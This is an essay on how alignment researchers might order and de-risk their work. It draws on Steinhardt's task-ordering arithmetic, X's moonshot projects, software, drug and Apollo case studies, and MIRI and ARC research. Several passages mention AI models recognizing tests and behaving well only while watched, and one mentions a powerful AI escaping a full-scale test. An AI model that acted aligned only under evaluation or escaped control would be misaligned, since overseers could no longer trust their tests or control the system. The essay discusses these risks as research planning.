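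The same disagreement came back with better models. Hubinger wrote that choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want would be a close call, but he would probably choose Claude. Yudkowsky replied that Claude had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance to matching the human. He thinks none of the model's real preferences would grow into humane values if extended that far. Hubinger answered that much depends on how the preferences are extended.

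### Choosing work while people disagree

Nobody can rule out any of these candidates yet, so the field has reason to spread its effort, with more going to parts that seem more likely to fail and where extra work would help. Hubinger seems to take a similar view. He considers long-horizon training the most worrying route to misalignment, but he recommends nine kinds of work, including interpretability, model organisms, scalable oversight and better predictions of how training generalizes.

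Some work is also useful whichever candidate turns out to be right. Soares, Wentworth and Hubinger disagree about what will go wrong, yet all three see value in interpretability. Hubinger argues that a smarter model can get better at acting aligned during a test, but won't necessarily get better at not thinking about the fact that it is acting. Researchers might therefore still get feedback from reading its internal computations after its behaviour has stopped being informative.

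People also tend to think the hard part is the part they already work on. Wentworth likes theory and thinks the field lacks it. Leike's team researches scalable oversight, and he says the unsolved problem is supervising work that people can't follow. Hubinger first described the long-horizon danger with co-authors in 2019 and still ranks it highest. This doesn't make any of them wrong, since people sensibly work on what they think matters most, but a newcomer can't tell whether the belief or the job came first.

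One way to check is to see whether researchers have ever changed their minds about their own candidate for the hard part. Hubinger lowered his estimate of the danger from pre-training in response to evidence, though he had never thought that most of the danger lay there. Leike's change was harder to make, because he had put his worry about reinforcement learning in a memo to his colleagues and then said publicly that he had been wrong.

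## When doing the hardest part first saves time

If a project needs several parts and one turns out to be impossible, any work already done on the others is wasted. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tried to work out which order of work wastes the least time.

Steinhardt used to start with the easiest part of a project. Often he would finish all the easy parts, then hit an obstacle in the hard one that forced him to scrap the whole plan. For example, he might spend a while checking that an algorithm had certain statistical properties, then realize that it was not flexible enough for realistic use. After more than a year of little progress, he changed his approach and began finishing about one project every four months. Other changes helped too, and one researcher's account of his own productivity is weak evidence, but the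 argument for starting with the hardest part doesn't depend on it.

### Time and the chance of failure

Starting with the hardest part is not always right either, because people call a task hard both when it is likely to fail and when it takes a long time. Steinhardt compares a long, tricky calculation, similar to ones he has done before, with a shorter task unlike any he has tried. He would do the shorter task first, because if it fails, he avoids several days of calculation.

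He then puts numbers on a similar choice. An easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90 per cent chance of success, while a hard task takes 4 hours and has a 40 per cent chance. Both must succeed, and he learns whether a task has failed only when he reaches the end of it. If he starts with the easy task, there is a 10 per cent chance that it fails and spares him the 240 minutes of the hard one:

0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes saved on average.

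If he starts with the hard task, there is a 60 per cent chance that it fails and spares him the 30 minutes of the easy one:

0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes saved on average.

So he should do the easy task first, though on a project of four and a half hours this saves him an average of only six minutes over starting with the hard one. He should start with the hard task if it takes 2 hours instead of 4, or if the easy task has a 95 per cent chance of success. In either case, starting with the easy task saves an average of 12 minutes compared with doing both tasks, while starting with the hard task saves 18.

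Steinhardt thought this method would become impractical for longer projects, because a researcher would have to compare every possible order, and ten tasks have more than 3.6 million. A shortcut much older than his essay avoids these comparisons. The researcher divides each task's time by its chance of failure and starts with the task with the lowest ratio. The easy task's ratio is 30 / 0.1 = 300 and the hard task's is 240 / 0.6 = 400, so the easy task comes first.

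The shortcut works because of what happens when two neighbouring tasks swap places. Say that task A takes time T_A and succeeds with probability p_A, and likewise for task B. Doing A first takes T_A + p_A × T_B on average, since the researcher attempts B only if A succeeds. Doing B first takes T_B + p_B × T_A. A little algebra shows that A should come first when

T_A / (1 − p_A) < T_B / (1 − p_B).

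Whenever two neighbours are in the wrong order, swapping them shortens the expected time, and enough swaps will sort the whole list.

The rule comes from problems such as factory inspection. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem* (Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar) describes an inspector who runs several tests on a manufactured item, each with its own cost, and stops as soon as the item fails one. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) reports that Mitten and Boothroyd in 1960 and Kadane in 1969 each found the rule independently.

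An inspector learns nothing until the test is over, but a researcher often sees that a task is doomed well before the end. Steinhardt's other method therefore assumes that failure can show at any moment, and is as likely to show in one minute as in the next. If p is the task's chance of success and T the time it takes to complete, failures arrive at a rate of −ln(p) / T, and the researcher should start with the task that has the highest rate. For the same two tasks:

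Easy task: −ln(0.9) / 30 ≈ 0.0035 per minute.

Hard task: −ln(0.4) / 240 ≈ 0.0038 per minute.

The hard task now comes first, though in this example the better order saves little more than a minute. The rule is the same as the inspector's. A task that can fail early takes less time on average than its full length, and dividing this average time by the chance of failure gives the lowest ratio for the task with the highest rate.

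Most real choices are not so close. In another of Steinhardt's examples, one task takes 12 hours and has a 90 per cent chance of success, while another takes 2 hours and has a 65 per cent chance. Starting with the 2-hour task saves 4.2 hours on average, while starting with the 12-hour task saves 0.2. The 2-hour task's failure rate per hour is about 25 times higher. He says he made up these numbers and in practice only sorts chances of success into rough groups, which is good enough when the failure rates differ by a factor of 25.

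### A longer project with invented numbers

Alignment projects take much longer than a few hours, and the hard part tends to be both the slowest and the most doubtful. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that the easy part of a project takes 6 months and has a 95 per cent chance of success, while the hard part takes 24 months and has a 20 per cent chance. Failure shows only at the end. The expected lengths are:

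Hard part first: 24 + 0.2 × 6 = 25.2 months.

Easy part first: 6 + 0.95 × 24 = 28.8 months.

The team should start with the hard part even though it takes four times as long. The easy part's ratio is 6 / 0.05 = 120, and the hard part's ratio is lower as long as its chance of success is under 80 per cent. Researchers who put that chance at 5 per cent and researchers who put it at 50 per cent would therefore choose the same order.

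People who favour easier work first usually claim that it helps with the hard part. With the same numbers, starting with the easy part saves time only if it shortens the hard part by more than about 3.8 months, from 24 to less than about 20.2. Some easy work would help that much, such as building software that the team will use every day for two years. Steinhardt notes that tools are hard to fit into his scheme, because building them early speeds up all later work, but people who build them later know better what they need.

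Easier work might also make the hard part more likely to succeed. Expected months per successful project takes this into account, while expected length alone doesn't. If the team starts with the hard part, it succeeds 19 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.95) and needs about 133 months per success (25.2 / 0.19). If starting with the easy part raised the hard part's chance from 20 to 23 per cent, the team would need slightly fewer months per success. So a team that can keep trying new projects would do slightly better to start with the easy part if it expects at least this much improvement. Cotra and Wentworth would probably disagree with each other about whether to expect it.

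The order of work is a separate question from how much effort each part deserves. As with parts A, B and C earlier, improving the weakest part helps most if effort can improve it, and the weaker that part is, the less the others can add. Suppose a plan needs three parts to succeed, and their chances are 90, 90 and 5 per cent. The plan then has about a 4 per cent chance of success. Doubling the hard part's chance raises that to about 8 per cent. Making both easy parts certain raises it only to 5 per cent, the same gain as raising the hard part's chance from 5 to 6.2 per cent. But if ten people working for five years would leave the hard part at 5 per cent, their time is better spent on the easy parts, even though that can add at most one percentage point.

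### De-risking

Researchers can learn whether part of a project can work by doing it, but Steinhardt thinks they gain more by looking for a way to find out with less work, which he calls de-risking. He advises de-risking every part as far as possible before carrying out the work. He guesses that sorting tasks by failure rate makes a researcher two or three times as efficient, and that de-risking increases efficiency much more.

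One of his examples is a project that needs a large dataset and a model trained on it. Preparing the dataset takes a long time, and the researcher can't train the model without it. But the researcher can first download a few thousand examples, read several of them and compute some simple statistics. If the data turn out to be unsuitable, the researcher finds out before preparing the rest.

Another technique is to build a system with a fake version of its difficult part, perhaps one that looks up the right answers, and see how well the system works. If it performs badly even with the fake, the difficult part is not worth building. Steinhardt warns against this when the fake replaces the main source of doubt. In that case he would fake everything else and build the doubtful part. Mathematicians can do something similar by looking for a counterexample before attempting a proof, or by running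 a simulation to see whether the claim seems true.

A pilot study would save the 30-month project more time than the right order does. Again with invented numbers, say that a 2-month pilot exposes half of the cases in which the hard part is doomed, and never rejects a hard part that would have worked. The hard part then passes the pilot 60 per cent of the time, and the expected length is

2 + 0.6 × 24 + 0.2 × 6 = 17.6 months.

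That is 7.6 months less than going straight to the hard part, whereas choosing the right order saved 3.6 months. Moonshot companies build much of their practice on the same idea. In alignment, sandwiching is an attempt at such a pilot, since it lets researchers test supervision methods before a superhuman system exists. A pilot helps only if it tends to fail when the real thing would fail, and Yudkowsky doubted that sandwiching does.

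A failed pilot can also mislead. Steinhardt points out that if an idea has three steps that affect one another and can each go ten ways, a researcher who tries one version has tested only 0.1 per cent of the 1,000 combinations. He therefore asks why an attempt failed, and tries to show that a whole family of approaches will fail for the same reason. He once spent months on several approaches to a problem before he saw that they all had the same flaw, although he had all the data he needed after a couple of weeks. He doesn't rule out an approach because he feels discouraged. When he feels pessimistic about one but cannot show that it fails, he often ends up more optimistic about it. Wentworth expects to learn from failures on the hard part in much the same way, and the advice applies equally to experiments on current models.

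### Why the rule fits alignment badly

The inspector's rule rests on assumptions that Agnetis and colleagues spell out, and alignment research breaks most of them.

One assumption is that the parts are independent, so the result of one test gives no information about the others. In alignment, people who favour tractable work expect solving one part to make others easier, as Anthropic claims of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Failures may also be linked, if many safety methods stop working at about the same time. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reports that finding the best order for dependent tests is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of tests grows. A fast method can find an order that takes at most four times as much testing effort as the best one. Computing the best order for a handful of parts is easy, but the calculation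 requires an estimate of how the results are linked, and researchers disagree about that.

The rule also assumes that tests never pass a part that doesn't work. A model that recognizes a test can break this assumption, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In the 30-month project, the hard part should still come first as long as its test catches more than a quarter of failures. But even when test errors don't change the order of work, they can make a pass unreliable. If the test catches only half of failures, a hard part that passes has a one in three chance of working. An ordinary project that continues after a false pass wastes another 6 months, but a company that releases a powerful AI after one could do much greater damage, which the formula leaves out.

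Freedom to drop the project matters even more, because the team saves time only by stopping. If it would carry on after a failure, the project takes 30 months in either order. Researchers can drop an approach to alignment that fails, but the field has to try another as long as companies go on building more capable systems.

When only one of several alternatives has to work, the order is reversed, and a team should start with the one that offers the best chance of success for the time it takes. Applied to time, Ünlüyurt's rule is to divide the time each alternative takes by its chance of success and try the lowest ratio first. In an invented example, one approach takes 6 months and has a 30 per cent chance of success, while another takes 24 months and has a 60 per cent chance. Their ratios are 20 and 40, so the team should try the 6-month approach first, which gives an expected total of 22.8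 months instead of 26.4. Within a single plan, a team should look early for the part that will fail, but a field choosing among whole plans should begin with quick ones that might succeed. Some of the disagreement between Soares and his critics may come from using one rule in a situation that calls for the other. Soares would answer that a plan that doesn't address the hard part has no chance of success, so its ratio is infinite however quick it is.

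An early failure still has some value if people can act on it. Soares now hopes for an international agreement to stop building dangerous AI, and Anthropic says it would try to persuade the world to stop if alignment proved insoluble. Both would benefit from getting clear evidence as soon as possible that the hard part can't be solved in time.

Finally, the inspector works alone and has no deadline. A larger team can work on several parts at once, and with a deadline it may have to. In the 30-month project, two teams starting together would finish in 24 months if everything succeeded. If the easy part failed, both would stop after 6 months, so on average they would use 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 12 = 29.1 team-months of work, compared with 25.2 for one team that starts with the hard part. Finishing 6 months earlier if everything succeeds is worth the extra 3.9 team-months to anyone who thinks time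 is the scarcest resource.

Agnetis and colleagues studied this version of the problem, with several testers and a fixed deadline, and showed that finding the best schedule is hard in general. The obvious way to extend the inspector's rule, by always choosing the group of tests with the lowest cost for its chance of failure, can go badly wrong. In one of their examples, two testers have two days to run three tests. If the example's adjustable number is 100, the tests are:

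- a free test that passes 99 per cent of the time
- a test that costs 1 and passes 1 per cent of the time
- a test that costs 100 and passes 99 per cent of the time.

Under the extended rule the testers run only the free test on the first day, because a test without cost has the lowest possible ratio. That leaves both of the others for the second day, at an expected cost of almost 100. If they run the cheap, doubtful test on the first day instead, it nearly always fails and they don't have to pay for the expensive one, so the expected cost is about 2. The mistake is to use up a day on the free test. Researchers who spend their early years on easy work because it takes little effort could make the same mistake if powerful AI arrives soon. Even so, Agnetis and colleagues found in experiments that swapping pairs of tests until nothing improved produced schedules close to the best.

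### When a distant question guides nearer ones

All these rules assume a fixed list of parts. In research, answering a hard question can also change which easier questions are worth asking. The economists Carnehl and Schneider (2025) model this effect in *A Quest for Knowledge*. They start from Medawar's advice to study the most important problems one can solve, and point out that how important and how solvable a problem is both depend on what people already know.

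In Carnehl and Schneider's model, questions lie along a line, with similar questions close together. The answers follow a Brownian path, a random jagged line on which nearby points tend to have similar values, so someone who knows one answer can guess its neighbours well and more distant answers badly. The model's measure of uncertainty is the variance of a guess, which beyond the last known answer equals the distance from it. People act on a guess only if its variance is below some threshold. If that threshold is 10, they act on guesses up to 10 steps past the last known answer.

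A new discovery makes guesses better in the gap between it and what people already knew. If it lies very close, there are few questions in the gap, and people could already guess most of the answers. If it lies very far away, guesses about the middle of the gap are too uncertain to use. For a discovery d steps beyond the frontier, up to 40 steps, the benefit with a threshold of 10 is

d − d² / 60.

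A discovery is worth the most, 15, when it is 30 steps away. At 60 steps, it is worth only about 11.5, because the middle of the gap is out of reach.

The 60-step question is therefore a mistake if judged by its immediate benefit, but answering it helps whoever comes next. The question halfway across the gap then has a known answer 30 steps away on each side, so its variance is 15, compared with 30 for a question 30 steps beyond the frontier, which has a known answer on only one side. Searching for an answer takes more effort when its variance is higher, so the 60-step discovery makes the middle question easier to answer and more likely to be answered.

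Carnehl and Schneider compare two sequences of discoveries at a particular cost of research. In the first, a funder has a researcher answer a question 30 steps beyond existing knowledge. The next researcher, who bears the cost of the search and gets credit only for immediate benefits, goes another 21 steps. Together the two discoveries are worth about 28.7. In the second, the funder has the first researcher answer a question 60 steps out, which the economists call a moonshot. The next researcher answers the question halfway, leaving two 30-step gaps worth 15 each, or 30 in total. Knowledge also extends 60 steps from where it started, compared with 51 in the first sequence.

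Without a funder, nobody in the model attempts a moonshot. Each researcher takes a step of 20 to 30, choosing too cautious a question and putting too little effort into answering it. The funder should pay for a moonshot only when it is patient enough and the cost of research is neither very low nor very high. When the cost is low, ordinary steps are already the right size, and when it is very high, the next researcher will probably fail to fill the gap. Questions much further away than a moonshot don't help either, because they are too far from existing knowledge to guide later researchers.

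*A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* (Gans, 2026) analyzes a version with two periods and no research costs, and finds that an ideal planner would never jump far ahead and then fill in the gap. This is because, with the numbers above, two ordinary steps of 30 are also worth 30 in total, but the first is worth 15 straight away instead of 11.5. The result is consistent with Carnehl and Schneider, who say that moonshots are pointless when research costs nothing, but it means the case for moonshots rests on correcting researchers who choose questions too close to what they already know.

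Alignment researchers who work backwards from the full problem, as Wentworth does, could take some encouragement from this. If they worked out what an aligned superintelligence would require, even in a form nobody could use yet, others would know which experiments on current AI systems lead towards one. Cotton-Barratt's "rising sea", by contrast, resembles the step-by-step progress that researchers in the model make on their own.

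The model is much less useful for judging whether an attempt at a distant question will succeed. It assumes a funder can control everything the first researcher does, including the chance of an answer, at no cost. The result survived when Carnehl and Schneider added that cost in numerical tests, but the model doesn't cover questions that may have no answer. It assumes that failed attempts add nothing to knowledge, whereas Wentworth expects to learn from them. It also weights every question equally, while many alignment researchers think a few questions matter far more than the rest.

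The condition that the funder be patient also fits poorly with expecting powerful AI soon. A funder who thinks there is time for only one more discovery should choose the 30-step question, since there will be no time to fill in the gap behind the 60-step one. Carnehl and Schneider reach a related conclusion about funders who can intervene only rarely. If an earlier moonshot is still unconnected to the rest of knowledge, and ordinary research is going reasonably well, such a funder should usually connect it before starting another. In alignment, this would favour funding tests of existing theories, such as Wentworth's idea that capable minds share certain concepts, on the networks that companies are training now.

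## How engineers and moonshot programs test the riskiest assumption first

Astro Teller runs X, the laboratory where Google's parent company, Alphabet, tries out improbable technologies such as self-driving cars. *Tackle the Monkey First* (2016) gives his version of Steinhardt's advice. Suppose somebody wants a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. Teller says they should work on training the monkey and spend no time building the pedestal, because nobody will need it if the monkey can't learn to talk.

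Steinhardt asked how much time a team can save by choosing the right order, while Teller focuses more on why teams choose the wrong one. The boss will eventually ask for a progress report, and a finished pedestal makes a better impression than a list of reasons why monkeys can't talk. Annie Duke, who writes about decision-making, adds that building the pedestal first makes it harder to quit, because people hate to feel that they have wasted what they already put in. The team may therefore keep training a monkey that it would otherwise have given up on.

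### How X decides what to stop

Teller described X's method in Mahajan's *Astro Teller on the X approach to innovation* (2025). A project needs a huge problem, a science-fiction-sounding product that would solve it, and some new technology that offers a way to begin. He would reject a proposal for a time machine if the person proposing it couldn't say how to start, because the idea would not be a testable hypothesis. Hamming used almost the same example to explain why a problem isn't important unless there is a way to attack it.

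According to notes on a talk he gave for the podcast Future Around & Find Out, his advice is to "greenlight everything", then stop most projects quickly under kill criteria agreed in advance. Every three months he asks teams what they have learned. He told Mahajan that he wouldn't mind a teleporter taking a decade to build, as long as he didn't have to wait a decade to find out whether it was working. If two ideas compete for money, each team spends three to six months gathering evidence, and X then funds the one with the better ratio of reward to risk.

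Teller wants people to take on ideas with a one-in-a-hundred chance of working, and they would be foolish to agree if X rewarded only success. He says X therefore considers what people learned when it decides promotions and pay. Its staff write a post-mortem of each dead project, and the collection, "Tales from the Crypt", has more than a thousand entries. But Teller says he can't promise an electrochemist another job at X when a project ends, which must give some electrochemists a reason to delay bad news.

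At the AfroTech conference in 2025, Teller put X's hit rate at 2 per cent. According to AfroTech, he was counting companies that become enduring businesses six years after leaving X. A sceptical Polish profile, Spider's Web's *Wizjoner czy ściemniacz na usługach Big Techu* (2026), gives a similar figure, 1.5 per cent, but counts the 30 ideas that X put into practice out of about 2,000 it had examined in sixteen years. Teller wrote in *Bringing Moonshots to Market* (2026) that X evaluates hundreds of ideas every year, which would add up to well over 2,000. The rate is low on any count, but nobody outside X can say exactly what it is a percentage of. It is also little help in judging the method unless we know what the failures cost.

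### Fuel from seawater

The best-documented project that X stopped early is Foghorn, which aimed to make carbon-neutral liquid fuel from seawater. In the summer of 2013, someone at X read a paper by the researcher Matthew Eisaman describing the process, and Kathy Hannun volunteered to lead a team to investigate it. She told the story in *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel* (2016).

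The team expected to be able to make the fuel. It doubted that the fuel could compete with petrol, which then cost the equivalent of about $8 a gallon in the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia. Marketing, distribution, profit and similar items would take about $3 of that, which left

8 − 3 = 5 dollars a gallon for production.

Before starting, the team agreed to walk away if it could not expect to reach $5 within five years.

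About half the work then went into estimating costs. A chemical engineer on the team, who had built cost models for oil refineries, made sure the estimates included maintenance, labour and taxes. The team used experiments on a small prototype to estimate the cost of extracting carbon dioxide from seawater, and asked people in the industry what hydrogen would cost. The estimated cost of the fuel was $10 to $15 a gallon, according to Spider's Web, or two to three times the limit. Hannun ended the project after two years, before anyone had spent money on turning the prototype into a sturdier system. X (2021) later attributed the project's end to the cost of carbon dioxide and hydrogen.

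Hannun had expected to know easily when to stop, but found it surprisingly hard. The numbers were clear, but there was always a slim chance that a breakthrough was near, and people praise inventors for persistence. She concluded that such decisions almost always rest on probability, not certainty, so she recommends choosing the stopping criterion before the team has put money and feelings into the project.

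Foghorn's hardest problem was also unglamorous. Turning seawater into fuel makes a good story, and the team's prototype did it, but a cost estimate led them to end the project. A team that cared mainly about the chemistry could have put off that estimate for years.

### Balloons and kites

X's Project Loon put off that question for most of a decade. Its balloons served as phone masts about 20 kilometres up, for places without coverage. *Loon Library* (Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team began in 2011 with a weather balloon and off-the-shelf radio parts. By 2013 a balloon had circled the world in 22 days. In 2017 Loon gave 200,000 people in Puerto Rico basic connections after a hurricane. It began its first commercial service, in Kenya, in 2020, and in January 2021 Alphabet announced it was closing the company.

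Loon's chief executive said, in a statement quoted by 9to5Google (2021), that the company had not found a way to get costs low enough for a lasting business. GSMA Intelligence's *The end of Project Loon* (2021) also cites a lack of viable partnerships with phone companies. Outsiders can't easily check the costs. Hackaday's *Google Loon's Internet Balloons Come Back to Earth* (2021), citing a report in Slate, says each balloon lasted about five months and cost tens of thousands of dollars to replace. At that rate, keeping one balloon in the air would take 2.4 balloons a year. Alexander and colleagues write that lifetimes consistently exceeded 300 days, which would reduce the number to about 1.2.

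They also defend the order of work, arguing that it is almost impossible to know at the beginning whether a feasible technology will support a business, because somebody has to build it first. That is partly fair, since nobody in 2011 knew how long a balloon could last. But in *Loon's Final Flight* (2021), Teller describes the intended customers as the people least able to pay, and the team could have estimated what they would pay long before 2020. His statement mentions no threshold agreed in advance. In *Some tech for development experts are ready for Loon's last flight* (2021), Cheney reports complaints that the project had drawn attention and funding away from proven technology. Loon's laser links did survive as the basis of Taara, now a separate company.

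Makani took even longer. Kitesurfers founded it in 2006 to generate electricity with turbines on a tethered kite, and Alphabet bought it in 2013. Its chief executive, Fort Felker, explains in the foreword to Echeverri, Fricke and colleagues' *The Energy Kite* (2020) that the team enlarged the kites in huge steps and took on new challenges before it had all the answers to earlier ones, because the world urgently needs clean power. Still, according to X's *From Kiteboard to Energy Kite*, the engineers tested the motors of the 600-kilowatt kite, then made it hover while a crane supported it, and only later let it fly freely.

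The kite flew well but produced far less power than the team had designed it for. Echeverri and colleagues could not say whether such kites would ever compete with ordinary wind turbines, which had become much cheaper in the meantime. In a statement carried by Maritime Professional's *Alphabet Winds Down Makani*, Felker said the company shifted its focus to becoming commercially viable after it left X in 2019. Alphabet stopped funding the company in early 2020.

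These projects are weak evidence that Foghorn did it right and the other two did it wrong, because almost everything known about them comes from people who ran them, and X talks about Foghorn because it illustrates the rule so neatly. X can also afford many failures, since Teller has said that one success, the AI group Google Brain, paid for the whole laboratory. Companies that followed the same rule and went bankrupt rarely publish their lessons. The rule's mistakes are also hard to see, because nobody finds out whether an abandoned project would have worked. Waymo, X's self-driving car project, became a separate company in 2016 and was offering rides in three cities by early 2025, but it might have been abandoned too if X had demanded competitive prices within five years.

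### Software in cycles

Software engineers have a more formal version of the rule. Barry Boehm, then at the American defence contractor TRW, set it out in *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (1988). Many teams at the time completed the specification, then the design, then the code, and found their worst problems in testing. Boehm proposed that they work in cycles. In each cycle, a team states its objectives and options, identifies the biggest remaining risk, and finds a cheap way to reduce it. It then builds the next version and decides whether to continue.

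The main risk determines what kind of work a team does. If the team is unsure whether users will understand the screens, it builds a rough prototype and lets them try it. If the main danger is that fifty programmers will produce parts that don't fit together, it writes a traditional detailed specification. Boehm treated the whole project as a test of the hypothesis that new software would improve some operation. A team that finds the hypothesis false should stop.

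Boehm reported that TRW had used the method to build a set of programming tools, and that every project that fully used them raised its productivity by at least 50 per cent. This shows that the tools were good, but it is weaker evidence for the method, because he had no second team building similar tools in the usual order for comparison.

Boehm acknowledged the method's main weakness, which is that it relies on developers to recognize their own risks. He warned that an inexperienced team may specify the parts it understands in great detail and say very little about the parts it doesn't. Unless an experienced reviewer notices, the project will seem to be making progress while it heads for disaster, because the team is building the pedestal first without realizing it.

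### Drugs that fail early

Drug companies usually test a new drug for safety in a small Phase I trial, look for signs that it works in Phase II, and confirm this in large Phase III trials. In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly estimated that each new drug costs about $1.78 billion to develop, counting failures and the cost of capital. In their model, only 34 per cent of drugs got through Phase II. Raising that to 50 per cent would cut the cost of a new drug to about $1.33 billion, while a drop to 25 per cent would raise it to about $2.3 billion.

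Their remedy, which they called "quick win, fast fail", was to find out as early and cheaply as possible whether a drug does what its designers think it does. Fewer drugs would then reach the expensive trials, and a larger share of those would succeed. The company could spend the savings on further early research.

Lilly had already set up a small unit called Chorus to work this way. Paul Owens and colleagues reviewed its first decade in *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (2015) and reported large savings in time and money, though they were describing their own organization. AstraZeneca, another drug company, reported a bigger change after it began asking harder questions about its candidate drugs early. The share that made it through Phase III rose from 4 per cent between 2005 and 2010 to 19 per cent between 2012 and 2016. The company changed many things in those years, so it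 is hard to say how much of the gain came from the early questions.

A drug can pass an early test and still fail later. The US National Institute of Mental Health funded "fast-fail" trials of psychiatric drugs, including one that Andrew Krystal and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020. They gave 89 patients who had lost much of their capacity for pleasure either a placebo or a drug now called aticaprant. The main test was whether the drug increased activity in a part of the brain involved in reward, not whether patients recovered, and the drug did increase that activity. Johnson & Johnson took aticaprant into Phase III for depression, then stopped in March 2025 because it did not work well enough.

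The designers of the early trial got an answer to their question. If the drug had not affected the brain's reward system, they could have dropped it after 89 patients. It did affect that system, so they ruled out only one possible reason for failure. One drug can't show that the approach is wrong, but it shows that passing a cheap test can be much less informative than failing it.

### Rehearsing for the Moon

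NASA reached the Moon partly by practising much easier tasks than a landing. In ten crewed flights between March 1965 and November 1966, Project Gemini's astronauts learned to stay in orbit for up to two weeks, meet and dock with other spacecraft, and work outside their own. Barton Hacker and James Grimwood describe the project in NASA's official history, *On the Shoulders of Titans* (1977).

Meeting another spacecraft was harder than it sounded. On Gemini 4, James McDivitt tried to fly back to his spent rocket stage by pointing at it and firing his thrusters, but that changed his orbit and he drifted away. Six months later, Gemini 6 met Gemini 7 and flew within a few feet of it. Spacewalkers on several flights overheated and exhausted themselves on simple jobs. On the last flight, Buzz Aldrin, who had practised underwater and had better handholds and foot restraints, worked outside for hours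 without much trouble.

In one sense this is the opposite of Teller's rule, since NASA spent a lot of money on tasks it expected to manage. But these tasks weren't pedestals, because engineers knew Apollo depended on them. In 1962, NASA chose a plan in which two spacecraft would meet in orbit around the Moon, and astronauts would die if the meeting failed. Earth orbit was a safer place to find out whether the engineers could make it work.

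NASA also started on the worst engineering problem before Gemini was over, as Roger Bilstein describes in another official history, *Stages to Saturn* (1980). The F-1 engines for the Moon rocket suffered from combustion instability, violent swings in pressure that could destroy an engine in a fraction of a second. From 1962, engineers ran about 2,000 full-scale tests. They set off small bombs inside running engines to cause the instability, then changed the design until the swings died out by themselves. They solved the problem largely by trial and error, without a complete theory.

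Apollo had enough money and people to do both kinds of work at once, so NASA did not have to choose between them. Apollo is also only one success, and NASA might have reached the Moon without Gemini, though it would have had to learn about rendezvous some other way.

### Whether alignment meets the conditions

Hannun's team could say exactly which assumption it doubted, test that assumption cheaply, recognize a failure, and end the project. Alignment researchers can do some of this.

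Alignment researchers can name some of their doubtful assumptions. Hubinger's worry about long-horizon training is specific enough to test. Wentworth's candidate, that the field doesn't understand agency, is much harder to turn into a number like $5 a gallon. Boehm's warning applies here too: researchers who misjudge the risk can carefully run cycle after cycle on the wrong problem.

A cheap test is harder to find. Foghorn's team could use existing prices, but Loon's had to build its balloons to learn how long they lasted. Research on superhuman AI is closer to Loon, because the systems that would settle the question don't exist. Researchers can still test some parts early, as sandwiching does for supervision. They can also provoke failures deliberately with model organisms, as the rocket engineers did with bombs. But an AI powerful enough for a full-scale test might escape, whereas the F-1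 engine explosions were confined to the test stand.

Failure may also be hard to see. A project that needs fuel at $5 a gallon can tell when its fuel costs $10, but a model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over. Even without deception, a method can pass an early test and fail later, as aticaprant did. Tests with a planted goal avoid part of the problem, because a method that can't find the goal has failed, however well the model behaved.

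Hannun's team could also walk away from its project. When X closed Foghorn, people kept buying petrol and were no worse off than before. The alignment field can't walk away like that while companies keep building more capable systems. Makani's engineers also thought their work was urgent, and they used that as a reason to go ahead before they had their answers.

A company could set a kill criterion for building the AI itself. Hannun had a numerical target, a boss who praised people for quitting and no sales to lose, and she still found the decision to stop painful. A company that earned billions from the system it was testing would find stopping much harder.

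## What direct attempts on the hard part have produced

Hannun's team at X learned within two years that it should stop. People who work directly on the hard part of alignment have spent much longer and found neither a solution nor a clear reason to give up. MIRI, which has the longest record, had its agent foundations researchers choose questions about reasoning and goals that nobody knew how to answer even in principle. They looked for mathematical answers before considering whether a computer could use them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) designs ways to train AI systems and then looks for hypothetical cases where those methods would fail. John Wentworth looks for concepts that any capable mind would share.

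### MIRI and agent foundations

One of MIRI's questions was how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical claim it hasn't had time to check. Standard probability theory doesn't help, because it assumes a reasoner already sees every logical consequence of its beliefs. An AI that designed its own successor would face this question, since it could not work out in advance everything the successor's program would do.

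In 2016 a MIRI team that included Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen published an answer, which they called logical induction. They imagined a market in mathematical statements. A share in "the trillionth digit of π is even" pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price works as a probability. The team required that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the market always charged 70 cents for shares like this one, each about a digit that nobody has computed yet. About half the digits of π are even, so a trader who sold one share for every digit would make an average of

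70 − 50 = 20 cents a share

for as long as the market lasted. Prices that meet the requirement therefore have to settle near 50 cents before anyone computes the digits. The team proved that a program can produce such prices, although the program is far too slow to use.

This is a good definition of sensible belief for a reasoner with limited time, but it doesn't tell developers how to aim an AI at anything. When Soares wrote that the kind of work he favours would take a century, he had in mind MIRI-supported researchers such as Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy.

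MIRI has since put most of its effort elsewhere. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists it under agent foundations with ten full-time staff and gives 2024 as the year it closed, but MIRI itself is still open. A researcher who left in early 2026 to do independent technical work said that most of its people now work on communications and policy. He said MIRI had never entirely stopped technical research, because nobody wants to halt AI forever and people will eventually need a technical solution. In April 2026, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a study of whether developers could secretly train AI across scattered computers during an international pause.

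One MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, defended the earlier work, calling the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and saying many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. That may be true, but it concerns the work's influence, whereas Soares was judging how close the work was to a solution.

### How ARC breaks its own proposals

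Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, ARC had a reputation for work that was unusually abstract even for an AI safety organization.

Christiano proposes a way of training an AI, tries to think of plausible experimental results that would make it fail, and changes the proposal to deal with them. Computer scientists similarly want an algorithm to work on every input, not only the usual ones. Christiano considers only plausible results, though, not the worst imaginable ones, and when Cotra described the method in 2021 she admitted that "plausible" is hard to define.

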